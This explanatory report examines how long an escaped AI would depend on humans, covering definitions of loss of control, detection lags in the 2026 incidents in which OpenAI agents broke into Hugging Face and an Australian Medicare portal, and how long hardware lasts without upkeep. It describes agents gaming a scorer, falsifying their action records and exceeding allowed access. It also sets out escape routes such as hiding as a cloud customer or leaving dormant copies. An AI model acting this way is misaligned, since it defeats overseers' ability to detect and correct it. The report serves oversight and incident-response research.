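# How long an escaped AI would depend on humans before it could no longer be stopped

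## What counts as escape, and when can humans no longer contest an AI's position?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system escapes when it starts running, or becomes able to keep itself running, on computers that its developer does not control. In the early days of computing, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both voiced the fear that machines might escape human control. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI now lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess.

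A large AI model is physically a file of weights, the numbers set by training, and this file is what escapes. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run one copy of the model or thousands. Normally the developer keeps the weights in data centres that it owns or rents, records what the copies do and can stop any of them. After an escape, it can no longer record or stop the copies running elsewhere. Somebody still owns the machines running those copies, perhaps a cloud company whose customer paid with a stolen card, but the owner may not know there is anything to stop.

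Wherever an AI runs, it needs chips, which need electricity and cooling and eventually wear out. People operate the power stations, swap the failed parts and run the factories that make new chips. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users do not want it to pursue, would therefore depend at first on the people who have most reason to stop it. The window is the time between the escape and the moment when no human action could still remove or defeat the AI. A long window would give people time to discover the escape, argue about it and recover from mistakes, while a short one would force them to rely mostly on what they had prepared in advance.

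### Escape is narrower than loss of control

Most of the literature uses the term "loss of control", but definitions vary considerably. The EU's Code defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for policymakers, sets a much higher bar, requiring that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code with the previous edition of that review and showed that the difference matters in practice. The Code's wording arguably covers things that have already happened, such as a coding AI wiping a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The review's wording excludes such cases because people could easily regain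 control.

Neither definition can mark the start of the window. Under the Code's wording, the window opened some time ago, in cases where nobody risked losing anything permanently. Under the review's wording, it opens only once recovery has become very hard, which is close to the end. Asking where the AI runs is a cruder test, but it identifies an event that can be dated.

The test is awkward to apply to models whose developers publish the weights, because every copy that a stranger downloads runs beyond the developer's reach. Such a copy changes little for the question here as long as the stranger can and would switch it off. This section is concerned with copies that keep themselves running with no such person in charge.

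It is disputed whether current systems could do this. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on how well they measured what they claimed to measure. They had two studies on autonomous replication, the ability of an AI to copy itself and keep the copies running. One suggested that systems have this ability and the other suggested that they don't, and the review rated the evidence "speculative". The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about those of late 2026.

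Humans can also lose control of AI without any escape. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively cede control, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption by AI could make humans lose control even if no AI gained it. An AI that people trust with their companies and ministries does not need to break out of a data centre. The period in which humans could still stop such an AI has no clear start, so estimates that begin with an escape do not apply to it.

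### Four end points

Writers who ask when it would be "too late" may have any of four different things in mind.

**People can no longer find every copy and switch it off.** This condition is weaker than it sounds, because people who cannot locate every copy might still be able to keep the copies from doing much. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats containment as the first aim of a response and allows that a contained AI may survive. Containment works by restricting what the paper calls survival dependencies: data centres, networks, power, production and robots. But people would have to maintain these restrictions until they had eliminated every copy, because an AI could leave dormant copies on scattered devices that could become active again.

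**People can no longer defeat it.** An AI's position is uncontestable when humans could no longer dislodge it, even by acting together and using everything they have. A related term is decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the term as now prominent in arguments about which country or company will build the most advanced AI first.

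An AI with a decisive strategic advantage would also hold an uncontestable position, but an AI could hold such a position without that advantage. A nuclear-armed state can be practically immune to conquest without ruling anyone else, and an AI might likewise be impossible to remove while most people went on living much as before. When Holden Karnofsky, an AI risk analyst, writes that AI could defeat humanity, he means something much more extreme, that it could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

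Whether humans can still contest an AI's position depends on people as well as on the AI. Gruetzemacher sorts incidents by whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible" and treats the boundary as movable. For example, engineers may move a case from "impossible" to "extremely costly" by giving power plants a physical shutdown that only humans can operate. The definition also assumes that humans act together, which they may not. If governments would never agree to cut the power, humans lose the practical ability to stop the AI before they lose the theoretical ability, and how much earlier depends on politics.

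**It no longer needs people.** An AI population in this condition is usually called self-sufficient, a term from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra imagines that every human suddenly dies. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could then go on making more copies of itself indefinitely. The population includes the AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that maintain that industry. Just staying switched on would require endless repairs to power lines and buildings. Growth would require mining quartz, making silicon wafers, etching chips and building new power stations.

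Cotra's test concerns what people have built and put to work. An AI that could run power-plant construction through robots does not pass if humans still do the construction, because if they died it might not get the robots built in time. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Before then, she expects an ambiguous period in which robots work in most places, humans do odd jobs, and nobody is sure how replaceable those humans are. In a later conversation with a sceptical journalist, Timothy B. Lee, she called full self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone". In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee also discuss weaker milestones, which depend on how many people an AI population needs and whether those people must be experts or could follow the AI's instructions through an earpiece.

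The phrase also has a narrower use that is easy to confuse with hers. In *Import AI 467*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark reports on a prototype computer virus built by academic and industry researchers. The virus uses AI models to break into computers, then runs those models on the graphics chips it finds there. The headline calls it "self-sufficient", but although the virus finds its own computing power, people still make, power and repair every machine it infects.

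Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but never regain any real influence over the future. They stress that evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for another. An AI that could wreck the world economy would still need another way to reach scattered populations that depend little on modern infrastructure.

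### How the end points relate

If people cannot defeat an AI, they cannot switch off all of it either, so the first end point comes no later than the second. Human extinction would normally come only after the AI is self-sufficient because, as Cotra argues, AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would be destroying themselves too. This applies to an AI that must keep running to achieve its goals and that judges its own needs correctly. An AI that was indifferent to its survival, or that misjudged its supply of spare parts, could kill everyone sooner.

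AI systems could become self-sufficient before or after humans lose the ability to contest their position. Cotra allows that AI systems might effectively take over the world, and hold it securely, while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. They might also reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need. Self-sufficiency could also come first. If companies automated mines, chip factories and power stations under full human authority, the resulting AI population would pass Cotra's test for self-sufficiency while any large air force could still destroy it.

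She prefers to forecast self-sufficiency partly because it is relatively easy to define, whereas people disagree about what would count as a takeover. But the chance to stop an AI ends when its position becomes uncontestable, which is harder to recognise than self-sufficiency. A forecast of self-sufficiency can stand in for a forecast of that point only with an added argument that people would keep the upper hand for as long as the AI needed them.

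The choice of end point can move the answer by years. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a post on X (quoted in a footnote by Amadori and colleagues) that an irrecoverable loss of control now seemed 1–5 years away and real-world human extinction 10–20 years away. His estimates leave a gap of 5 to 19 years between the two events.

His figures do not measure the window, because he counts from the time of writing rather than from an escape, and the route he has in mind, economic competition or "psychological parasitism", requires no escape. They are also one person's rough judgement. But they illustrate that a person can consistently hold both short and long timelines, and that two forecasters who seem to disagree may be dating different events.

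### The window as a timeline

| Point | What has happened | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The AI runs only on its developer's computers but is gathering access, resources or helpers | Shut it down there, if they notice |
| Escape | Copies run on computers the developer does not control; the window opens | Find the copies and switch them off |
| Detection | People who can act learn of the escape | Begin to respond |
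| Removal fails | People can no longer find every copy and switch it off | Contain it by restricting chips, networks or power |
| Uncontestable position | People acting together could no longer dislodge it; the window closes | Nothing that would remove it |
| Self-sufficient AI | It could maintain and multiply itself without people | Depends on whether this comes before or after the uncontestable position |
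| Extinction | No humans are alive | Nothing |

Detection can come at almost any point in this sequence. In the best case, staff catch the AI while it is still preparing, and the window never opens. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, describes a hypothetical case in which detection comes too late to prevent escape. An AI inside a large laboratory spends several weeks obtaining extra computing power through requests that look legitimate, then uses compromised credentials to send copies of its weights to outside cloud servers. By the time researchers notice the unusual computing use and try to isolate the system, several outside copies are already running, and nobody can tell on which day the AI escaped.

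The length of the window may also depend on how much the AI prepared before it escaped. An AI that first spent months quietly collecting money, passwords and people willing to help it has already done part of the work, so its window may be much shorter than that of an AI that escapes with only its weights, even though both windows begin at escape. Any estimate of the window therefore depends on an assumption about what the AI brings with it, and authors do not always state that assumption.

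The point at which humans can no longer contest an AI's position is no easier to observe. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) notes that loss of control is fully observable only afterwards, when attempts to restore control may already be useless. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a low estimated chance of recovery does not show that recovery is impossible. People in such a crisis could give up too early, or keep trying after recovery had become impossible.

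Let *W* be the length of the window, from the AI's escape until humans can no longer contest its position, and let *L* be the detection lag, from the escape until people who can act learn of it. Those people have *W* − *L* to act. If *L* is greater than *W*, they learn of the escape only after they have lost the power to reverse it. A response that takes time *R* to decide on and carry out can succeed only if *R* is less than *W* − *L*, so cutting the detection lag by a month gives responders as much extra time as prolonging the AI's dependence on humans by a month.

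## How quickly are escaped AI agents noticed and removed today?

During 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computers. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Two of these cases, both involving OpenAI, have enough dates to calculate how long detection took.

Neither case was strictly an escape. The agents ran commands on outside machines, but the models generating those commands ran on computers OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could stop them once it knew. The cases are still the closest thing so far to a measurement of how long people take to notice.

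### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had reduced the models' safeguards so that the tests would show their full ability. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Their search led them to Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets.

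The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to write to one another, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, less than three days after the first message on the group's main message board. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

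Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dated the detection to "earlier this week", probably two to four days after the attack began. By the time of publication, the company had removed the intruders and rebuilt the affected machines. The commercial AI models it first tried to use for its analysis would not process the attack records, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to a model with published weights, ran it on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. But it did not know whose agents these were, and only their developer could stop them at the source.

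OpenAI did not know about its role either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd account activity inside its research systems, where other agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI does not count this activity as part of the Hugging Face attack, so it discovered its role partly by luck. Its investigation led to Hugging Face on 20 July, when the two companies shared their findings. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly the next day. Hugging Face had already found an address belonging to OpenAI in its investigation, so it might have made the connection without the alert.

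That is a lag of nine days from the start of the attack, which lasted less than three days. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, the last of them on the afternoon of 13 July. Their activity had begun to fall early on 12 July, when many of their runs ended. METR does not know why, but OpenAI cannot have ended the runs in response to the attack, which it had not yet discovered.

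### Earlier warnings, and the clean-up

People at OpenAI had seen parts of this much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note from one agent to others to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the tests.

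A third chance came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use knocked out an internal service. Security staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, took it offline and closed the gaps they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet and messaging one another again. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or recognize what the agents' communication meant.

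OpenAI took 55 days from 26 May to understand what its agents were doing, even though some of its staff had noticed part of it almost at once. The people who saw something strange had to get that information to the people who could stop it, and somebody had to recognise that the separate oddities were connected, so more sensors would not have shortened the delay much. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's monitoring never alerted the researchers running the evaluation.

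Once OpenAI understood what was happening, its first steps were quick. In the early hours of 20 July, responders shut down programs the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created and disabled their messaging channels. The company also blocked ExploitGym from running that day. Finding every version of the model took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked away the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it shut down one more version that staff had since discovered, which was handling little traffic.

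That last version may never have done any harm, but a company searching its own computers with its own records still needed nine days to find and switch off everything it wanted to switch off. Stopping the original agents also did not by itself undo what they had done. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found some of the material the original agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service.

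### The Australian Medicare portal, June to September 2026

The second case was a smaller intrusion with a much longer lag. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in San Francisco), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

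Nobody noticed the breach until OpenAI looked back over what it described as billions of agent runs. Its security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a warning to a government inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read the email the following afternoon during a daily check of that inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of it nine days after the email.

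| Event | Date | Days since the agents got in |
|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | | |
| Agents begin the attack | 11 July | 0 |
| Hugging Face detects the intrusion | about 13–15 July | 2–4 |
| OpenAI connects it to its own agents | 20 July | 9 |
| OpenAI shuts down the last version of the model | 29 July | 18 |
| **Medicare portal** (Australian dates) | | |
| Agent gets in | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI records the breach | by 12 August | at most 54 |
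| OpenAI emails the government | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Prime Minister's office learns of it | about 19 September | about 92 |

The harm appears to have been slight. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said that the portal held aggregated figures and no patient histories or bank details (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI found no sign that the agent had set up lasting access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had been slow to tell his government and promised to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems before the developer did, but the Australian government might never have known about this breach without the developer's email.

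### Why the next lag could be longer or shorter

Lags like these would matter a great deal if the window were short. If it lasted two weeks, a nine-day lag would leave five days to act, less than OpenAI needed to finish its clean-up. With the Medicare lag, the developer could have learned of the escape 40 days after the window had closed. If the window lasted several years, either lag would use up little of it.

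Two cases from one company are a small sample, and not a random one. It excludes breaches that nobody has discovered, which have the longest detection lags. OpenAI also supplied the dates for its own side of the events. METR agreed to examine mainly the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, and its review did not cover how OpenAI detected and handled the attack. Hugging Face's disclosure does independently establish when the victim knew of the attack.

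An AI that was trying to stay free would probably be harder to notice than these agents, which were trying to pass a test. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out the answers, but wrongly feared that the scorer would also check how they had found them. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents falsified small parts of the records of their own actions, but they did this to fool the scorer. OpenAI used records like these to reconstruct events afterwards, which it could not do for an escaped copy.

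Critics of the "rogue AI" story draw a more reassuring lesson. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, argues that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the Hugging Face attack a case of negligence. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face likewise thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

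If they are right, developers could shorten the lag considerably with ordinary security work, and some of OpenAI's evidence supports this. After the incident, OpenAI ran some of the agents' records through the automatic review system from its public products, which flagged many of the dangerous actions. It also found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the public ChatGPT's setup and instructions. OpenAI ran these tests itself, with the benefit of hindsight.

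Negligence explains how the agents got out more easily than why they carried on, since METR found that some recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. The incident can be both a case of negligence and a warning, because agents that were not trying to escape still did things a misaligned AI would need to do, and the people responsible for them did not notice in time.

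### Could a swarm of agents take over the internet?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months (March to September 2027) unless companies spent more time on safeguards, as ABC News reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). He was arguing that the industry should slow down, and was describing what agents might become able to do rather than predicting that they would do it.

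Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack and described a botnet, a network of AI agents linked by malicious software, that could do billions of dollars of damage. Even after that much damage, the AI would be far from unstoppable, because people would still run the power stations and data centres that the agents depended on.

Misra doubts that agents could get even that far. He told CBS News for *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet has no central switch or single operating system to compromise. It consists of many separate networks joined by millions of routers from different manufacturers, a diversity he called "a defense," and its designers built it to survive the loss of any part.

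Misra's argument is a strong reason to doubt a takeover of everything at once, but a weaker reason to doubt large disruptions, because many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. In 2024 a single faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and financial firms around the world. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, made a similar point to CBS News, saying that an attack need not reach the whole internet to be a disaster. An escaped AI trying only to survive could manage with a few poorly defended systems. Large companies can strengthen their defences, but schools, hospitals and water systems may take years to do the same. The resilience that Misra describes would also hinder people trying to cut an AI off, because the network would route around their blockades as it does around damage.

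### Where would the agents run?

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says the most capable current models need "massive data centers just to run them", and that the world has very little infrastructure that could host them. Advanced chips are already scarce, and governments restrict their export. Agents would need human help to get much more computing power. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas similarly expects criminals who use AI to become a serious danger only once they have dedicated computing power for long enough.

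Computing power probably limits an escaped AI more than the variety of systems on the internet does. A hijacked router or office laptop cannot run a leading model, so an AI could break into millions of machines and still have few that can run it. The shortage of suitable machines also helps people searching for the AI, because they could start with the data centres that hold the right chips.

But Thickstun's claim is too sweeping if it covers every useful model. Hugging Face, which is not a cloud computing giant, analysed the July attack with a capable open-weight model on its own infrastructure. The prototype virus mentioned earlier, which runs its AI models on the graphics chips it finds, shows that smaller models can already run on other people's hardware. An escaped AI that used a smaller model could hide in more places but would be worse at whatever it was trying to do.

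Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, thinks an AI could get around the shortage by becoming a customer of a cloud company. In the Gulf News article he describes an AI that arranges to run on the company's machines, which the AI's developer does not control. Nobody would turn it off, because it would be paying its bills or because whoever was paying did not know it was there. It could then spread by hacking more hardware or by getting hold of money such as Bitcoin.

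The cloud company could shut down such an AI, despite Aguirre's claim that "they can't unplug you," because it owns the machines and can close any account. The AI would survive only as long as it looked like an ordinary customer. His scenario is therefore plausible for a few copies but less so for a large population, which would have larger bills and use enough scarce chips to be easier to notice. The lags of 2026 may also understate the problem, because OpenAI could search its own records for misbehaving agents, while a cloud company in Aguirre's scenario would have to find one bad customer among many, probably without knowing that any AI had escaped.

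### Can current models copy themselves and keep running?

Thickstun says he would take the fear of a takeover more seriously if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. To do that, an AI would have to obtain a copy of its weights, find computers able to run them, get the copy working there and keep it running without drawing attention. Failing at any one of these steps would stop it.

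Few evaluations cover the whole sequence, and the two in the review by Uuk and colleagues disagreed. According to The Korea Times in *AI industry debate*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The review by Uuk and colleagues predates the summer's incidents, which were in effect an unplanned test of some parts of the sequence.

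The agents were good at getting into outside systems and keeping access for a while. Between 9 and 13 July they stored stolen credentials and other material in an account at an outside service, and used a customer's workspace at a cloud company as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. They also shared their discoveries, so that new agents could continue the work of agents whose runs had ended. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. An AI with a reason to hide could have made extensive use of these secrets.

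But all of this depended on OpenAI continuing to run the agents. They had reached other people's computers without moving their weights there, and their activity dropped when their runs ended. An escape would also require moving the weights out and running them elsewhere, which the incidents recorded in 2026 did not test.

For the most capable models, then, the main barriers are access to the weights and the shortage of machines that can run them. Developers are working to protect the weights. After the incident, OpenAI moved the weights of the main model involved into restricted storage and removed the copies from where its researchers had kept them. This doesn't help with models whose weights anyone can download, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. Once open models do, an AI of that strength would no longer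 have to steal its own weights. It would still have to rent or hijack scarce chips that other people power and repair.

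## How long would an AI's computers run without human upkeep?

Suppose that everyone who runs power stations, data centres and fuel lorries stopped work at once. This case is artificial, because people keep the electricity on for their own sake, and an AI on a cloud company's machines would benefit along with the company's other customers. But it helps show what an AI's computers depend on. Some parts of the system would fail within hours and others over decades, and the first essential part to fail would stop the AI.

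### Electricity fails first

Power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment, and grid operators keep the two in balance. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) gives the example of the February 2021 winter storm in Texas. The cold raised demand while freezing equipment cut supply, so operators had to disconnect customers until demand fell to what the remaining plants could produce. If nobody restores the balance, plants disconnect automatically to avoid damage, which reduces supply further and can force more plants to disconnect.

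In the Straight Dope column *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails*, the power-plant engineer SDStaff Una estimated how long power plants would run if all their staff suddenly disappeared. Una expected coal plants to fail first. Bulldozers feed them from an outdoor pile, and the bunkers inside hold roughly 8 to 24 hours of coal at full output. Operators also have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average, so many coal plants would shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas plants need less attention, but the pipelines supplying them would probably lose pressure in one to three days. Two nuclear operators guessed that a reactor might run for a few days to a week. Hydroelectric plants have few controls and draw water from a reservoir, so most would last days or weeks.

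The grid as a whole would fail sooner than many of its plants. SDStaff Una expected scattered blackouts within 4 to 6 hours, darkness across most of the United States and Canada within 24, and power at only a few isolated sites after a week. In the North American blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours even though operators were working to contain the failure. They kept some areas running as separate "islands", including one of nearly 6,000 megawatts in western New York, which they later used to restart the rest of the grid.

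This is one engineer's guess from about two decades ago. American utilities now burn much less coal and more gas, and have since added a lot of wind, solar and battery capacity. But most gas plants store little or no fuel on site, and some pipeline equipment needs electricity. Even if the estimate were several times too short, the grid would fail long before the computers wore out.

The assumption that nobody is at the controls matters more, because an AI that had broken into the control systems could do some of the operators' work itself. Una also considered a slower collapse in which operators have some warning. They would cut off whole districts, split the grid into islands and disable alarms that were not critical. Coal plants keep perhaps 45 to 60 days of fuel on site, which they could stretch to six months or more at reduced output, and nuclear plants could run for a year or more before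 refuelling. But Canadian reactors would stop within about a week without new fuel, because their operators replace fuel almost daily while the reactors run. Hydroelectric plants would run until an essential part wore out.

Software could do much of the switching in this slower scenario, but it cannot drive a bulldozer or replace a burst pipe. An AI with access to the control rooms but no robots might therefore keep some plants running for more than a day, though probably not for the months a skeleton crew could manage. It would have the best chance of keeping its power if it ran in a data centre close to a dam.

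Data centres also have backup generators, usually diesel. A site with three days of fuel would run for three days after the grid failed, or longer if the AI switched off most of the machines and kept only a few copies of itself running. Operators normally rely on fuel deliveries during a long outage, but without people there would be none.

Cooling needs the same electricity. A modern data-centre GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, gives off 700 watts or more as heat, according to Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. Pumps and fans carry that heat away. If they stop while the chips are working, the chips slow down and then shut down, so a broken pump can halt a room full of servers that still have power.

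### Networks and chips wear out much more slowly

If power and cooling somehow continued, most of the hardware would last for years. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) collects failure rates from several large computer clusters. At Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers and the switches in their racks fail each month, and 0.051% of those switches crash or develop critical errors. If the link failure rate stayed constant, about 93% of the links would still work after ten years without repairs.

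Large training runs stop far more often than you might expect from these rates, because a failure in any one of thousands of parts can halt the whole job. In one cluster of 3,000 GPUs, the mean time between failures peaked at 56.6 hours. When Meta trained an earlier model on 992 GPUs, it had to restart the run more than 105 times, or about once every 14 hours.

Better software has made such failures much less disruptive. Meta later trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs and kept more than 90% of the training time productive. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*, staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and automation handled the other failures. An AI could use similar software to move its work off broken machines, but this would not repair them.

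How quickly would the chips run out? Suppose that a constant fraction λ of the surviving chips fails permanently each year and nobody replaces them. The number left after *t* years is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ e^(−λ*t*),

where *N*₀ is the starting number, and half are left after ln 2 / λ years. Shilov puts the annual failure rate at about 9%, which would leave half the chips after 7.7 years.

An annual GPU failure rate of about 9% is probably too high for estimating how long an AI's computers would run without upkeep. It comes from the Llama 3 training run, in which GPU faults caused 148 interruptions and GPU memory caused another 72 over 54 days. Dividing those 220 interruptions by 16,384 GPUs and scaling up to a year gives this rate. The calculation counts every interruption as a failure, but many faulty GPUs work again after a restart.

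*Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an unsigned online estimate, puts permanent GPU failures at 4% a year. It draws partly on data from Delta, an academic supercomputer where 608 Nvidia H100 GPUs had eight permanent memory faults in 146 days, equivalent to 3.3% a year. At 4%, half the chips would have failed after about 17 years (ln 2 / 0.04).

Even the 4% rate is uncertain. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta and found that GPU memory ran over 30 times longer between errors, on average, than the rest of the GPU hardware. A rate based largely on memory faults could therefore miss many permanent failures elsewhere in the chip. But most errors are not permanent, so the true rate may be far less than 30 times higher.

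Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, provides a longer record. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* looks at the GPUs in Titan's coolest section. After six years, more than 90% of those in the best positions still worked, compared with just over 60% in the worst. If the GPUs failed at a steady rate, those shares imply annual failure rates of about 1.8% and 8.5%, and half-lives of about 39 and 8 years. Even within one well-cooled section, position seems to have made about a fivefold difference to a chip's expected life.

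Other figures suggest much shorter lifetimes. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If each failure permanently removed a server, half would be gone in 14 to 35 months. Shilov also reports a claim attributed to an unnamed Google architect that heavily used GPUs last one to three years. Goedecke traces the claim to what looks like a paid interview with an industry insider and gives evidence against it. Google has said that some of its own AI chips were still fully used after eight years, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

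Part of this disagreement is about money. A company may replace a working chip after a few years because a newer one does more with the same electricity. An AI that could not get new chips would not have that reason to discard old ones, and it could run them more gently to make them last.

A working chip may be useless if another chip in its server has failed. Data-centre GPUs typically sit eight to a server, and a large model may need all eight. If one chip failure disabled the whole server, servers would fail eight times as fast as chips. If 4% of chips failed each year, half the servers would be out of use in a little over two years. Software could regroup the remaining chips over the network, though the model would run more slowly, and robots could move chips between servers. Two years is therefore a pessimistic estimate for a well-prepared AI but a reasonable one for an AI without robots.

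| Part | How long it would last without people | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Most of the US and Canada dark within 24 hours | SDStaff Una |
| Backup generators | Until the fuel tank is empty | Depends on the site |
| Cooling | Until the power stops or a pump fails | Depends on the site |
| Network links | About 0.7% fail each year | *The Ghost in the Datacenter* |
| GPUs, if power and cooling continue | Half left after about 17 years | Calculated from the 4% rate in *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* |

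All the hardware rates come from staffed data centres with working power and cooling, and the 17-year figure extrapolates far beyond fairly short records. But the gap between hours of electricity and years of hardware life is so large that better data would be unlikely to change which fails first. An AI without people would lose its electricity first, and would have to solve that problem before the age of its chips mattered.

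### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

AI Impacts, a research group, argues much as Cotra does that an AI that killed everyone at once in something like today's society would probably doom itself too. Nobody would be left to run the grid or replace its GPUs, which AI Impacts expects to last about five to seven years. The group was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who in 2022 compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second.

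A very capable AI could learn to do all this work, but AI Impacts argues that it could not be confident of its skills until it had tested them, so killing everyone beforehand would risk its own future. Testing them first would involve work such as making chips or maintaining its own power grid, which people would notice much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

AI Impacts thinks the AI could instead force or persuade skilled people to keep working, but that this would be hard because it would need the cooperation of specialists around the world. The argument fails for an AI that doesn't care about its own survival, but so does much of the usual reason for expecting an AI to seize power, which is that it has long-term goals and needs resources to pursue them. AI Impacts accepts that murder-suicide would remain possible.

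A reader objected that the AI Impacts argument overstates the difficulties because it overlooks obvious ways the AI could reduce them. The failure rates above support part of this criticism. The argument is weaker on chips, since an AI could run on a small share of them and keep the rest as spares for a decade or more. It is stronger on electricity, because a grid failure would leave the AI with a few days of power at most unless it had arranged another supply.

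An AI could also misjudge its own needs. Another reader imagined a weaker system that acts like a film villain, does enormous damage and only later finds that nobody is left to do its repairs.

The argument gives an AI that plans ahead a reason to wait. It doesn't show that the AI would stay harmless while it waits, and the AI could quietly prepare its own power supply without testing a whole chip industry.

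### Could an AI live on scavenged parts?

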